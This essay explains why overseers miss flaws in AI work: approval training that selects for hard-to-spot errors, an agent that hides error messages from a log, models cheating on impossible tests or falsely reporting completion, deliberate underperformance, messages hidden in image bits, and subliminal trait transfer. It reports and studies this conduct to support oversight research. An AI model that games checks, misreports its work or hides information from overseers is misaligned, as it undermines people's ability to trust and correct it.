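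A third way is to have the second model answer the question itself and check whether the two answers match. The table gives the probability that each method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia with a source text | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
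| Measure surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Answer again and compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Asking the models outright barely beat guessing on the first two tasks, although they couldn't reason before replying. On mathematics, redoing the work was far better than either way of reading it. But an overseer can only redo work she can do herself, so redoing it is least useful for the work she most needs help with.

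Gorbett and Jana conclude that on knowledge questions a checker doesn't have to be more capable than the model it checks, as long as its training was different enough for it to make different mistakes. In their best example, Qwen-7B detected OLMo-7B's wrong answers with a score of 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing. The two models are the same size, but Qwen was more accurate, answering 72% of the questions correctly compared with OLMo's 56%. The comparison across all pairs of models supports the conclusion more strongly, because a larger gap in accuracy didn't go with better detection on these questions.

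On trivia with a source text, scores were higher when the two models differed more in accuracy, averaging 0.78 for pairs with large gaps and 0.59 for pairs with small ones. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was within one percentage point of it in accuracy, the score was 0.42, so right answers surprised it more than wrong ones. A model that lacks the same facts as the one it checks can't be relied on to notice errors about those facts. The study didn't test a checker less accurate than the model it checked, which is the case scalable oversight is about.

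### How training on approval raises the miss rate

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model that has learned to predict people's judgements provides the scores that guide training. Flaws that people catch lower an output's score, so training makes them rarer. But an output whose flaws people miss scores as well as a correct one, so such outputs become more common and the remaining flaws are increasingly the kinds that people miss.

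Suppose a model writes 100 flawed memos. In 80 the flaw is crude, and the manager misses 10% of crude flaws. In the other 20 it is subtle, and she misses 90% of those. She accepts 8 memos with crude flaws and 18 with subtle ones, so her miss rate is 26%. If training reverses the proportions, she accepts 2 with crude flaws and 72 with subtle ones, and her miss rate rises to 74%, even though she is as good at spotting each kind of flaw as before. Training can cause this through selection alone, without the model intending to deceive her.

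Training also rewards correct work, so it may make the model better at the same time. The share of outputs that the overseer approves is

*a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*,

and training on approval can increase *a* by raising either *c* or *m*. When the model is right 90% of the time, misleading the reader has little to offer, because a one-point rise in *m* adds only 0.1 points to *a*. When the model is right 10% of the time and *m* is also 10%, a one-point rise in *m* adds 0.9 points, exactly as much as a one-point rise in *c*. On hard tasks, then, training will tend to raise whichever is easier to raise. If *m* goes from 10% to 50% while *c* stays at 10%, approval climbs from 19% to 55%, and a developer who tracks only approval will think that the model has become much better.

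*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, proves a more general result for overseers who see only part of what an AI system does. Let *J* be the average value of what the system achieves and *J_obs* the average value that the overseer believes it achieves. Then

*J_obs* = *J* + *E⁺* − *E⁻*,

where *E⁺* is the average amount by which she overrates the results and *E⁻* the average amount by which she underrates them. Training on her feedback maximises *J_obs*. Unless the best behaviour also happens to look best, a system that maximises *J_obs* must have a higher *E⁺* than the best system, a lower *E⁻*, or both. A lower *E⁻* can be harmless, since it means that the overseer gives credit where it is due, but it can also waste effort, as when a child vacuums only the rooms where a parent is sitting.

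In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software, the overseer sees only the log, and the agent can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose a successful installation scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. If the log shows an error, the overseer gives −1. If the log shows no error, she thinks success is 90% likely and gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Hiding the error message after a failed installation therefore raises the agent's score by 1.8, even though the software still isn't installed. Reading the log for longer wouldn't help the overseer, because it contains no sign of the failure.

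The theorem assumes unlimited data and training that has made the system perfect at pleasing the overseer. It shows the direction in which training pushes a system, but not how far real training pushes it.

### An experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues measured the size of this effect in two small models. One was the question-answering model described above, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version of the question-answering model to score well on a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and another version to score well on a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. The other model wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs on their own test cases, so their judgements did not rest on inspection alone.

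There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how the students worked. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a student's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two students' verdicts.

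| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained, the readers rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every case, so the increase wasn't limited to a few gullible people. If half of the programs had been correct and the students had accepted all of those, the share of accepted programs that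 were flawed would have risen from 23% to 32%.

Evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments kept to one answer and supported it with selected passages or invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students found it harder to read and relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

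Both models are tiny and old by 2026 standards, and real programming feedback is richer than two simple tests. The reward for programs also had an obvious gap that training could exploit. The chatbot preference result is harder to dismiss because developers used such preferences to train and compare their models.

### Newer models and harder work

Developers now test for this behaviour with programming tasks that have no honest solution, where a model should report that it can't do the task. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research had found a rate of 7% for GPT-5.4. Since *c* is zero on such tasks, every supposed solution that an overseer accepts is flawed, however low her miss rate.

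Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating somewhat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on impossible tasks 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The same instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's rate less, from 45.0% to 37.5%. These figures measure how often models attempt to cheat, not how often readers miss it. False reports matter more for an overseer who reads the summary instead of the code, and they have become much less common. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

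In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes missed flaws from his everyday work, where he had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. He once asked a model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't.

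Greenblatt found that models tended to skip the parts of a task that were difficult and hard to check automatically. He suspects that training rewarded them for this, because a grader is more likely to notice a failed attempt than a missing one. Using other models as reviewers helped, but a confident write-up sometimes persuaded them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better to reviewers than honest ones while achieving less.

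Sometimes a model could see a flaw but didn't mention it. Greenblatt had models build a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions revealed one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the model presented a tidy sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any problems, it identified this one immediately. The models that accepted all 24 altered dossiers might likewise have caught some of the defects if someone had asked about them specifically, but an overseer can only ask about a defect she already suspects.

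This is one person's experience with unusually demanding projects, and he admits that he often can't tell whether a model is misaligned or just not capable enough. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. Much alignment research is like that, and errors in it can lead people to trust an unsafe system.

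*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more optimistic about current models. It argues that people can still understand what these models do by reviewing it directly, and that reviewers need AI help mainly because there is so much to read. This is compatible with most of what Greenblatt describes. He recognised the unfinished conversion as soon as he looked for it, but the report gave him no reason to look.

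### Verifier's law

Under what Wei calls verifier's law, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five criteria for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality (which he calls low noise), and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

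His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1, meets all five criteria. AI research may be another example. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems are especially good at it, partly because developers put so much effort into it and because much of it is easy to verify.

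Wei also points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four criteria. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as he says himself, a benchmark that failed those criteria would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare the rate of progress against.

The criterion about noise should distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Suppose a reader approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and her mistakes are random. She still approves right answers four times as often, so training moves the model towards them, only more slowly than it would with a perfect reader. But if she approves 95% of wrong answers that quote an invented statistic, the model gets more approval by inventing statistics than by being right. More data averages out random mistakes, but it teaches the model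 to exploit systematic ones. The amount of noise can also change during training, because a check that tracked quality well on the original model's outputs may track it badly once the model has learned which flaws the check misses.

Automatic tests have the same weakness. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tests more than any other public model that METR, an independent evaluator, had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR estimates how long a task can get, in human working time, before a model starts to fail. For this model, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The tests were fast and gave definite results, but they no longer measured how long a task the model could handle.

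Wen and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that changed only the quality of the check, basing the reward on the true answers instead of a stand-in for human approval. Correctness improved, and when the models trained this way were wrong, they misled people far less often.

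## Properties that need tests, sources, experiments or time

Wen and colleagues could reward their models for true answers because they had an answer key. New work doesn't come with one, so an overseer who wants the ground truth has to get it from somewhere else. Looking up a citation may take a minute, and running a test suite may take an hour. A laboratory may need weeks to measure a new protein, and a forecast about the next three years takes three years to check. An overseer who can make only a few of these checks has to judge everything else by how it reads.

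### Looking up sources

A reference to a scientific paper has a fixed form, with authors, a year, a title and a journal. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citations in the age of language models, points out that a model can easily imitate this form, so an invented reference looks just like a real one. A reader has to search for the paper to find out whether it exists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they used a language model to filter out non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% to look up in Google Scholar. A title that fails every search may still be obscure or garbled instead of invented. Such titles existed before ChatGPT, so the researchers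 counted only the increase over the earlier rate. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

A single match confirms that a paper exists, but a failed search only makes it likely that the paper doesn't. The baseline method avoids this problem for the total number of invented references, but it doesn't identify which ones are invented.

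Moderators, reviewers and editors could have searched for the invented references, but they mostly didn't. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a large archive of preprints, got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include checking reference lists systematically. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. Invented references are rare, which helps explain this. In August 2025 they made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, or about one in 256. A reviewer who spent a minute on each reference would need more than four hours, on average, to find one.

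*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

Reading can still help the reviewer decide what to look up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases, then trained a classifier using only the text of each reference. Given one invented reference and one real one, the classifier rated the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% when the references came from models excluded from its training data.

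Suppose a classifier of about this quality catches 80% of invented references and wrongly flags 20% of real ones. Among 10,000 references, 39 of them invented, it flags 31 invented references and 1,992 real ones. More than 98% of its warnings are false, so a reviewer shouldn't reject a reference because of a warning alone. But if she looks up only the flagged references, she finds four-fifths of the invented ones with about a fifth of the searches.

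To check whether a cited paper supports a claim, someone has to read the paper. Checking whether an author has credited the right earlier work takes longer, because the reader needs to know what other work exists. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 experts grade solutions to ten problems, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the problems, but the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

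### Reviewing code without running it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He leaves open how far this depends on feedback from the real world, such as whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

If code might contain a trojan (hidden malicious code) or a way out of the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), a reviewer must read it carefully before running it. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

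A reader could in principle trace a program by hand, but the number of steps is usually far too large. The program's behaviour also depends on facts that aren't in its text. Suppose the memo's patch archives every order placed before 1 January 2021 and sends searches for those orders to the archive. The manager reads both date comparisons and finds them correct. But the company is in California, and the database stores times in Greenwich time, which isn't stated anywhere in the patch. An order placed at six in the evening on 31 December is stored as 1 January, so it stays in the main database, while a search for 31 December goes to the archive and misses it. A test with one order from that evening would expose the fault, if someone thought to run it.

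The answer to Leike's question therefore depends on the property. Reading is still the easier way to confirm that a patch never opens a network connection, if the patch is simple and the reviewer rejects anything she can't follow. Reading may never be enough to confirm that a patch "loses no orders on this database". Rewriting the code protects her from a hostile author but doesn't save her any of the work.

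Running the code doesn't always expose a hidden flaw either. Leike mentions that someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this attack would miss it when reading the training code, and could still miss it after running the code and getting a model that performs well on ordinary tests.

### What tests catch and what readers catch

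METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to complete each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted each task several times without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts.

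METR's reviewers read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that passed every test. The reviewers judged that the core function was missing or wrong in one of those four. Three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and all four came with too few tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, on tasks that took the developers 1.3 hours on average.

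In another attempt, the agent worked on Hypothesis, one of the two projects, which is a Python library that generates sample data for testing programs. The task was to make it accept type aliases, which are alternative names for kinds of data. The agent's code looked up what the alias stood for and generated data of that kind. This is short, easy to read and right in the ordinary case. But users can also register their own recipe for generating data for a particular alias, and the agent's code ignored such recipes. It failed two of the developers' tests that checked for this. A reader who didn't have that feature in mind would see nothing wrong, because the fault is a missing step. METR didn't measure how often readers miss faults like this, so the study doesn't show how often tests are needed to catch them.

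Both checks missed some differences because nobody had specified the right behaviour. In a task from the other project, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the developers' version returned nothing. The instructions didn't make clear which was right, and no test covered the return value.

Fifteen attempts by an old model are weak evidence of how well current models write code. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and style. But the difference between the checks doesn't depend much on the model, because passing tests is no evidence about documentation the tests don't cover.

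### Agents that test their own work

AI agents can now run their own tests, which should save the overseer the work of running them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and scored it with the benchmark's official evaluator. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was right.

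In one of their examples, such a check exposed a bug in a script that an agent had written to wait for a database to become available. To connect, the script had to split the database's address into its parts. When the agent tried an address that included a port number, an error message showed that the script had mistaken the host and port for the database's name, and the agent fixed the script.

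The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and just 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The averages fit together if about 31 of every 100 first solutions were correct, which gives roughly this picture:

| First solution | Agent's check finds an error | Agent's check finds none |
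|---|---|---|
| 69 wrong | 42 | 27 |
| 31 correct | 3 | 28 |

When an overseer reads "I tested this and found no errors", the solution falls in the right-hand column, where nearly half are wrong. Passing the check raises the odds that a solution is correct by a factor of only about 2.3.

Running code shows only what happens on the inputs tested, and here the agent chose those inputs. An agent that has misunderstood the task is likely to write tests that share the misunderstanding, much as the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved programs that passed the simple tests they thought of. The checks were still worth running, since accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the last, even though the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected.

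### Making the thing and measuring it

Physical products can be harder to test than code, because someone has to make them first and may need special equipment to measure them. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often don't contain the advertised amount of active ingredient. Measuring it requires expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take the supplement and see how they feel.

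Protein design has the same problem. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to all five of the company's chosen targets. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 35 of the 322 designs tested bound, or 10.9%. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a rate of 19%.

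Specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and selected the candidates to test. All 322 candidates had therefore passed a computer screening, but about nine in ten failed in the laboratory. On MotifBench, a benchmark scored entirely by computer, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. This result has not yet been tested in the laboratory.

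In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Anthropic measured how much computer scores can help. Two Claude models used open-source design programs to design proteins for 16 targets, and ranked 30 designs for each target in each run. Two independent laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped together during testing and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49% bound, so the ranking was informative, but about half of the top-ranked designs still failed. Anthropic's targets and methods differed from OpenAI's, so the two companies' success rates aren't a fair comparison of their models.

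A successful test also verifies only the property it measures. Anthropic's experiment showed which proteins bind, but it didn't determine the structure of any protein attached to its target, so it hasn't been confirmed that they attach in the way Claude planned. A protein that binds to its target in a laboratory also may not help a patient.

### Treatments and comparison groups

To find out whether a treatment works, researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover, and they need other patients to compare them with. If 60% of people recover from an illness without treatment, one patient's recovery after taking a drug is weak evidence that the drug works.

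Suppose the drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 70%. With *n* patients in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/*n* + 0.7 × 0.3/*n*) = √(0.45/*n*).

The true difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors when each arm has 180 patients, so a trial needs about 360 patients to have even a moderate chance of detecting the effect. Reading the AI's explanation of why the drug should work, however carefully, can't replace data from those patients.

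### Scoring forecasts

A single outcome can't confirm or refute a forecast such as "there is an 80% chance that the vendor will raise its prices this year", because either outcome is compatible with 80%. Judging the forecaster requires many forecasts and a way to score them.

The usual method is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. If the true chance is *q*, the average score is

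*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is unavoidable because it comes from the event's uncertainty. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. It is zero only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe.

If the true chance of each event is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% has an average Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 60% averages 0.20. The better forecaster leads by an average of 0.04 per question, but the gap on any one question is much larger. The better forecaster gains 0.12 if the event happens, and the worse one gains 0.28 if it doesn't. The worse forecaster is therefore ahead 20% of the time after one question. After ten questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead 12% of the time, and the two are tied another 20%.

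The standard deviation of the gap on a single question is 0.16, so over *n* independent questions the standard error of the average gap is 0.16/√*n*. The expected gap reaches two standard errors when

0.04 = 2 × 0.16/√*n*,

which gives *n* = 64. By then the worse forecaster is ahead only about 2% of the time. For other values, the same calculation gives

*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)².

Distinguishing a forecaster who says 75% from one who says 80% would therefore take 1,024 questions. Questions that depend on the same event, such as ten questions about one election, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

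A Brier score also means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on a public leaderboard in October 2025, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, did better with 0.081. GPT-4.5's score looks better than the 0.16 of the forecaster above who knows the true chance every time, but that comparison ignores how predictable the questions were.

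### What waiting showed about AI forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasters with professional ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a statistically significant lead of 20.03 points.

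The organisers got this result by collecting the forecasts, waiting for the events and scoring the forecasts against what happened, without judging the bots' reasoning. This was enough to establish that the professionals were better in mid-2025, but not which team was better in summer 2026, because the gap was so small compared with the variation between questions. Choosing the bots well also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench leaderboard, reached a similar result on a separate set of questions, concluding in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

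A good forecasting record gives the manager a reason to trust a bot's next forecast when she has to decide, before the outcome is known. This assumes that the next question is like the earlier ones. A record built on questions that resolve within months is weaker evidence that a bot can forecast a three-year saving, and by the time anyone can score three-year forecasts, the company will probably be using a different model.

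### Truth that never arrives

Some claims stay unsettled however long anyone waits. Suppose an AI recommends that a laboratory spend five years on one approach to understanding neural networks instead of another. After five years there will be papers and tools, but some experts will call the programme a success and others will say that it answered the wrong questions. Nobody will have seen what the same researchers would have achieved with the other approach. Unlike the forecast about storage costs, which gave a date and an amount of money, the claim that "this agenda is worth pursuing" has no outcome that all the experts would accept as settling it.

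Leike describes conceptual research on AI alignment similarly. He writes that the best available measure of progress is whether other researchers think there has been any, and that they largely disagree. He proposes working towards goals with measurable results, so that researchers can verify progress on those goals, though he acknowledges that they disagree about whether the measures point in the right direction.

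An overseer can also test a research proposal by asking for predictions that can be checked later. The AI might predict that within two years the approach will find hidden faults in at least eight of ten test models. If it finds faults in only two, that is evidence against both the approach and the AI's forecasting. Even if it finds them in nine, experts can still disagree about whether faults that researchers planted resemble the ones that matter. For some safety claims, the outcome that would settle the question is a disaster, so overseers can't safely wait for it.

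### Attaching the evidence

Once someone has done an outside check, later readers may be able to use the result by inspection. If an AI attaches the vendor's price list to a purchasing memo, a manager can compare the prices in a minute. A reader can see from a test log which cases someone tried and notice a missing one, such as New Year's Eve. Anthropic released the binding data for all 1,320 protein designs, so a reader without a laboratory can recount the 354 successes.

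The reader then has to check that the attachment is authentic. References have long come with a simple attachment, an identification number that leads to the paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic, each with an identification number from PubMed, an index of medical research. None of the five titles existed, and the numbers belonged to unrelated papers. A reader could have discovered within seconds that the numbers didn't support the references by looking one up.

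A test log is harder to authenticate because there may be no public record to compare it with. The log may come from an earlier version of the patch, or the AI may have invented it, since a language model can write "212 tests passed" without running any. The manager can get the log directly from the server that ran the tests, or run a few of the tests again. For a protein, she can ask the laboratory to send its measurements to her instead of to the AI. She still has to trust the server or the laboratory, but neither wrote the memo.

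## Properties of how the text was produced

The memo's claim "I ran the tests" is about the process that produced the text. Overseers care about many properties of this kind, such as whether a story is original, who wrote an essay, or whether a model did its best on an exam.

### Same text, different histories

Write *T*(*h*) for the text that a history *h* produces. Suppose that *T*(*h_1*) = *T*(*h_2*), and that some property holds for *h_1* but not for *h_2*. A check that reads only the text gives a verdict *f*(*T*(*h*)), and

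*f*(*T*(*h_1*)) = *f*(*T*(*h_2*)),

so the check is wrong about one of the two histories. A cleverer reader or a longer deadline may change *f*, but the two sides remain equal. Guessing doesn't help either. If the reader accepts the text with probability *a*, she is wrong with probability *a* when the property is absent and 1 − *a* when it is present. Her two error rates add up to 1, as they would if she had never seen the text.

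| Property | Text | One possible history | Another possible history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | A short story | The system composed it | The system reworded a story from its training data |
| Authorship | A student's essay | The student wrote it | A chatbot wrote it |
| Sincerity | "I see no risk in this plan" | The system detected no risk | The system detected a risk and left it out |
| Effort | Answers that score 60% on a test | The system did its best | The system missed questions on purpose |
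| Stated reasoning | Five steps that lead to answer B | The steps produced the answer | The system took B from a hint and added the steps |

The argument applies in full only when the texts are identical. Often one history makes a text likelier than another does, and then the text is evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the text under one history divided by its probability under the other.

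Suppose a lecturer receives 1,000 essays and knows from past years that a chatbot wrote about 10% of them. A certain phrase appears in 40% of chatbot essays and 2% of students' own, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds that a chatbot wrote a given essay start at 1 to 9 and rise to 20 to 9 if the essay contains the phrase, which is a probability of 69%. If the lecturer accuses every student whose essay contains the phrase, 18 of the 58 students she accuses are innocent, and she misses 60 of the 100 chatbot essays.

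The evidence weakens once writers know about it. If students who use chatbots delete the phrase until it appears in only 2% of their essays, the same rate as in other students' essays, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the phrase no longer helps the lecturer tell the two groups apart. Training can also make a telltale sign rarer in a model's outputs when evaluators mark it down.

### The plagiarised novel

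In 2016 Paul Christiano described a problem of this kind, which he called informed oversight. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate it with a system that writes novels. The system might copy a published novel and reword it enough that a text search wouldn't find the match. A reader who had both books would easily notice the copying, but she doesn't know which book to compare with the new one. Christiano argues that she can be more intelligent than the system and still miss the copying, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

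The published book would be a short witness for the plagiarism, since two authors don't write the same novel by chance. The system is better placed than the overseer to supply the book. To judge the novel properly, she needs to know what information the system had when writing it. If the system looked books up as it worked, a log can list them. But a model may also have memorised a book during training, and then the information is somewhere in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

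Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report with each piece of work. For a novel, the report could list the books the novel borrows from. The system's reward would be the overseer's rating of the novel plus a bonus for how informative the report is.

Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two parts of this reward can conflict. Suppose the overseer gives 10 points to a brilliant novel, 6 to an ordinary one and 0 to one she knows is copied, and adds a bonus only if the system reports its plagiarism. If the bonus is 4, the system gets 10 points for copying a brilliant novel and hiding it, 4 for copying and admitting it, and 6 for writing an ordinary novel of its own. If the bonus is 12, copying and admitting it scores highest. No bonus makes writing its own ordinary novel the best choice, because hidden copying always scores 10.

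Saunders proposes that the overseer rate each novel before she reads its report, using what she learned from all earlier reports, and give the bonus only for information that is new to her. The system then earns both rewards the first time it copies a novel and explains how. When it tries the same trick again, the overseer recognises it and gives nothing, so an ordinary original novel earns more. This works only if the explanations generalize. Naming one book helps her only with that book, but a report that explains the rewording method could help her catch every novel copied that way.

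He lists several weaknesses himself. The system gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. It may also learn to deceive the overseer long before it learns to explain the deception, and she couldn't detect the problem in the meantime. Some deceptive acts may have no explanation that generalizes.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders instead assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the concealment. For plagiarism, the set could be every published book. If the overseer had time to compare the novel with only one book, drawn at random from a million, the penalty for copying would have to be more than a million times the gain to deter it. The system would also have to take into account a penalty it would almost never receive in training.

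Nobody knows what form the reports should take in general. Taylor et al. note that a list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in the text or an offence the designers hadn't thought of. They also describe a system that draws pictures of cats and hides a message in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would otherwise be random. If the system encrypts the message with an accomplice's public key, an overseer without the matching private key has no effective way to distinguish it from random bits, however intelligent she is.

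### Numbers that carry a preference

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They told a teacher that it loved owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and discarded every output that broke the required format. This filter removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then trained a student with the same base model as the teacher on the remaining numbers and asked it for its favourite animal.

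Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues trained teachers to be broadly misaligned, and these teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

A teacher that didn't love owls could have written any one of these lines of numbers. The dataset as a whole must contain some evidence about the teacher, because the student learned from it. If each line multiplied the odds that the teacher loved owls by only 1.001, then 10,000 independent lines would multiply them by about 22,000. To use this evidence, an overseer would have to think to test for a love of owls and know how likely each kind of teacher was to write each line.

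Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that share the same base parameters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small vector Δ. On a given input, their outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number. To find out whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δᵀ:

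*η*Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*|*J*Δ|².

The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the input mentions owls, but it also doesn't show how much of a trait the student will acquire. It requires the teacher's parameters to differ from the student's, whereas in most experiments the teacher got its trait from a prompt.

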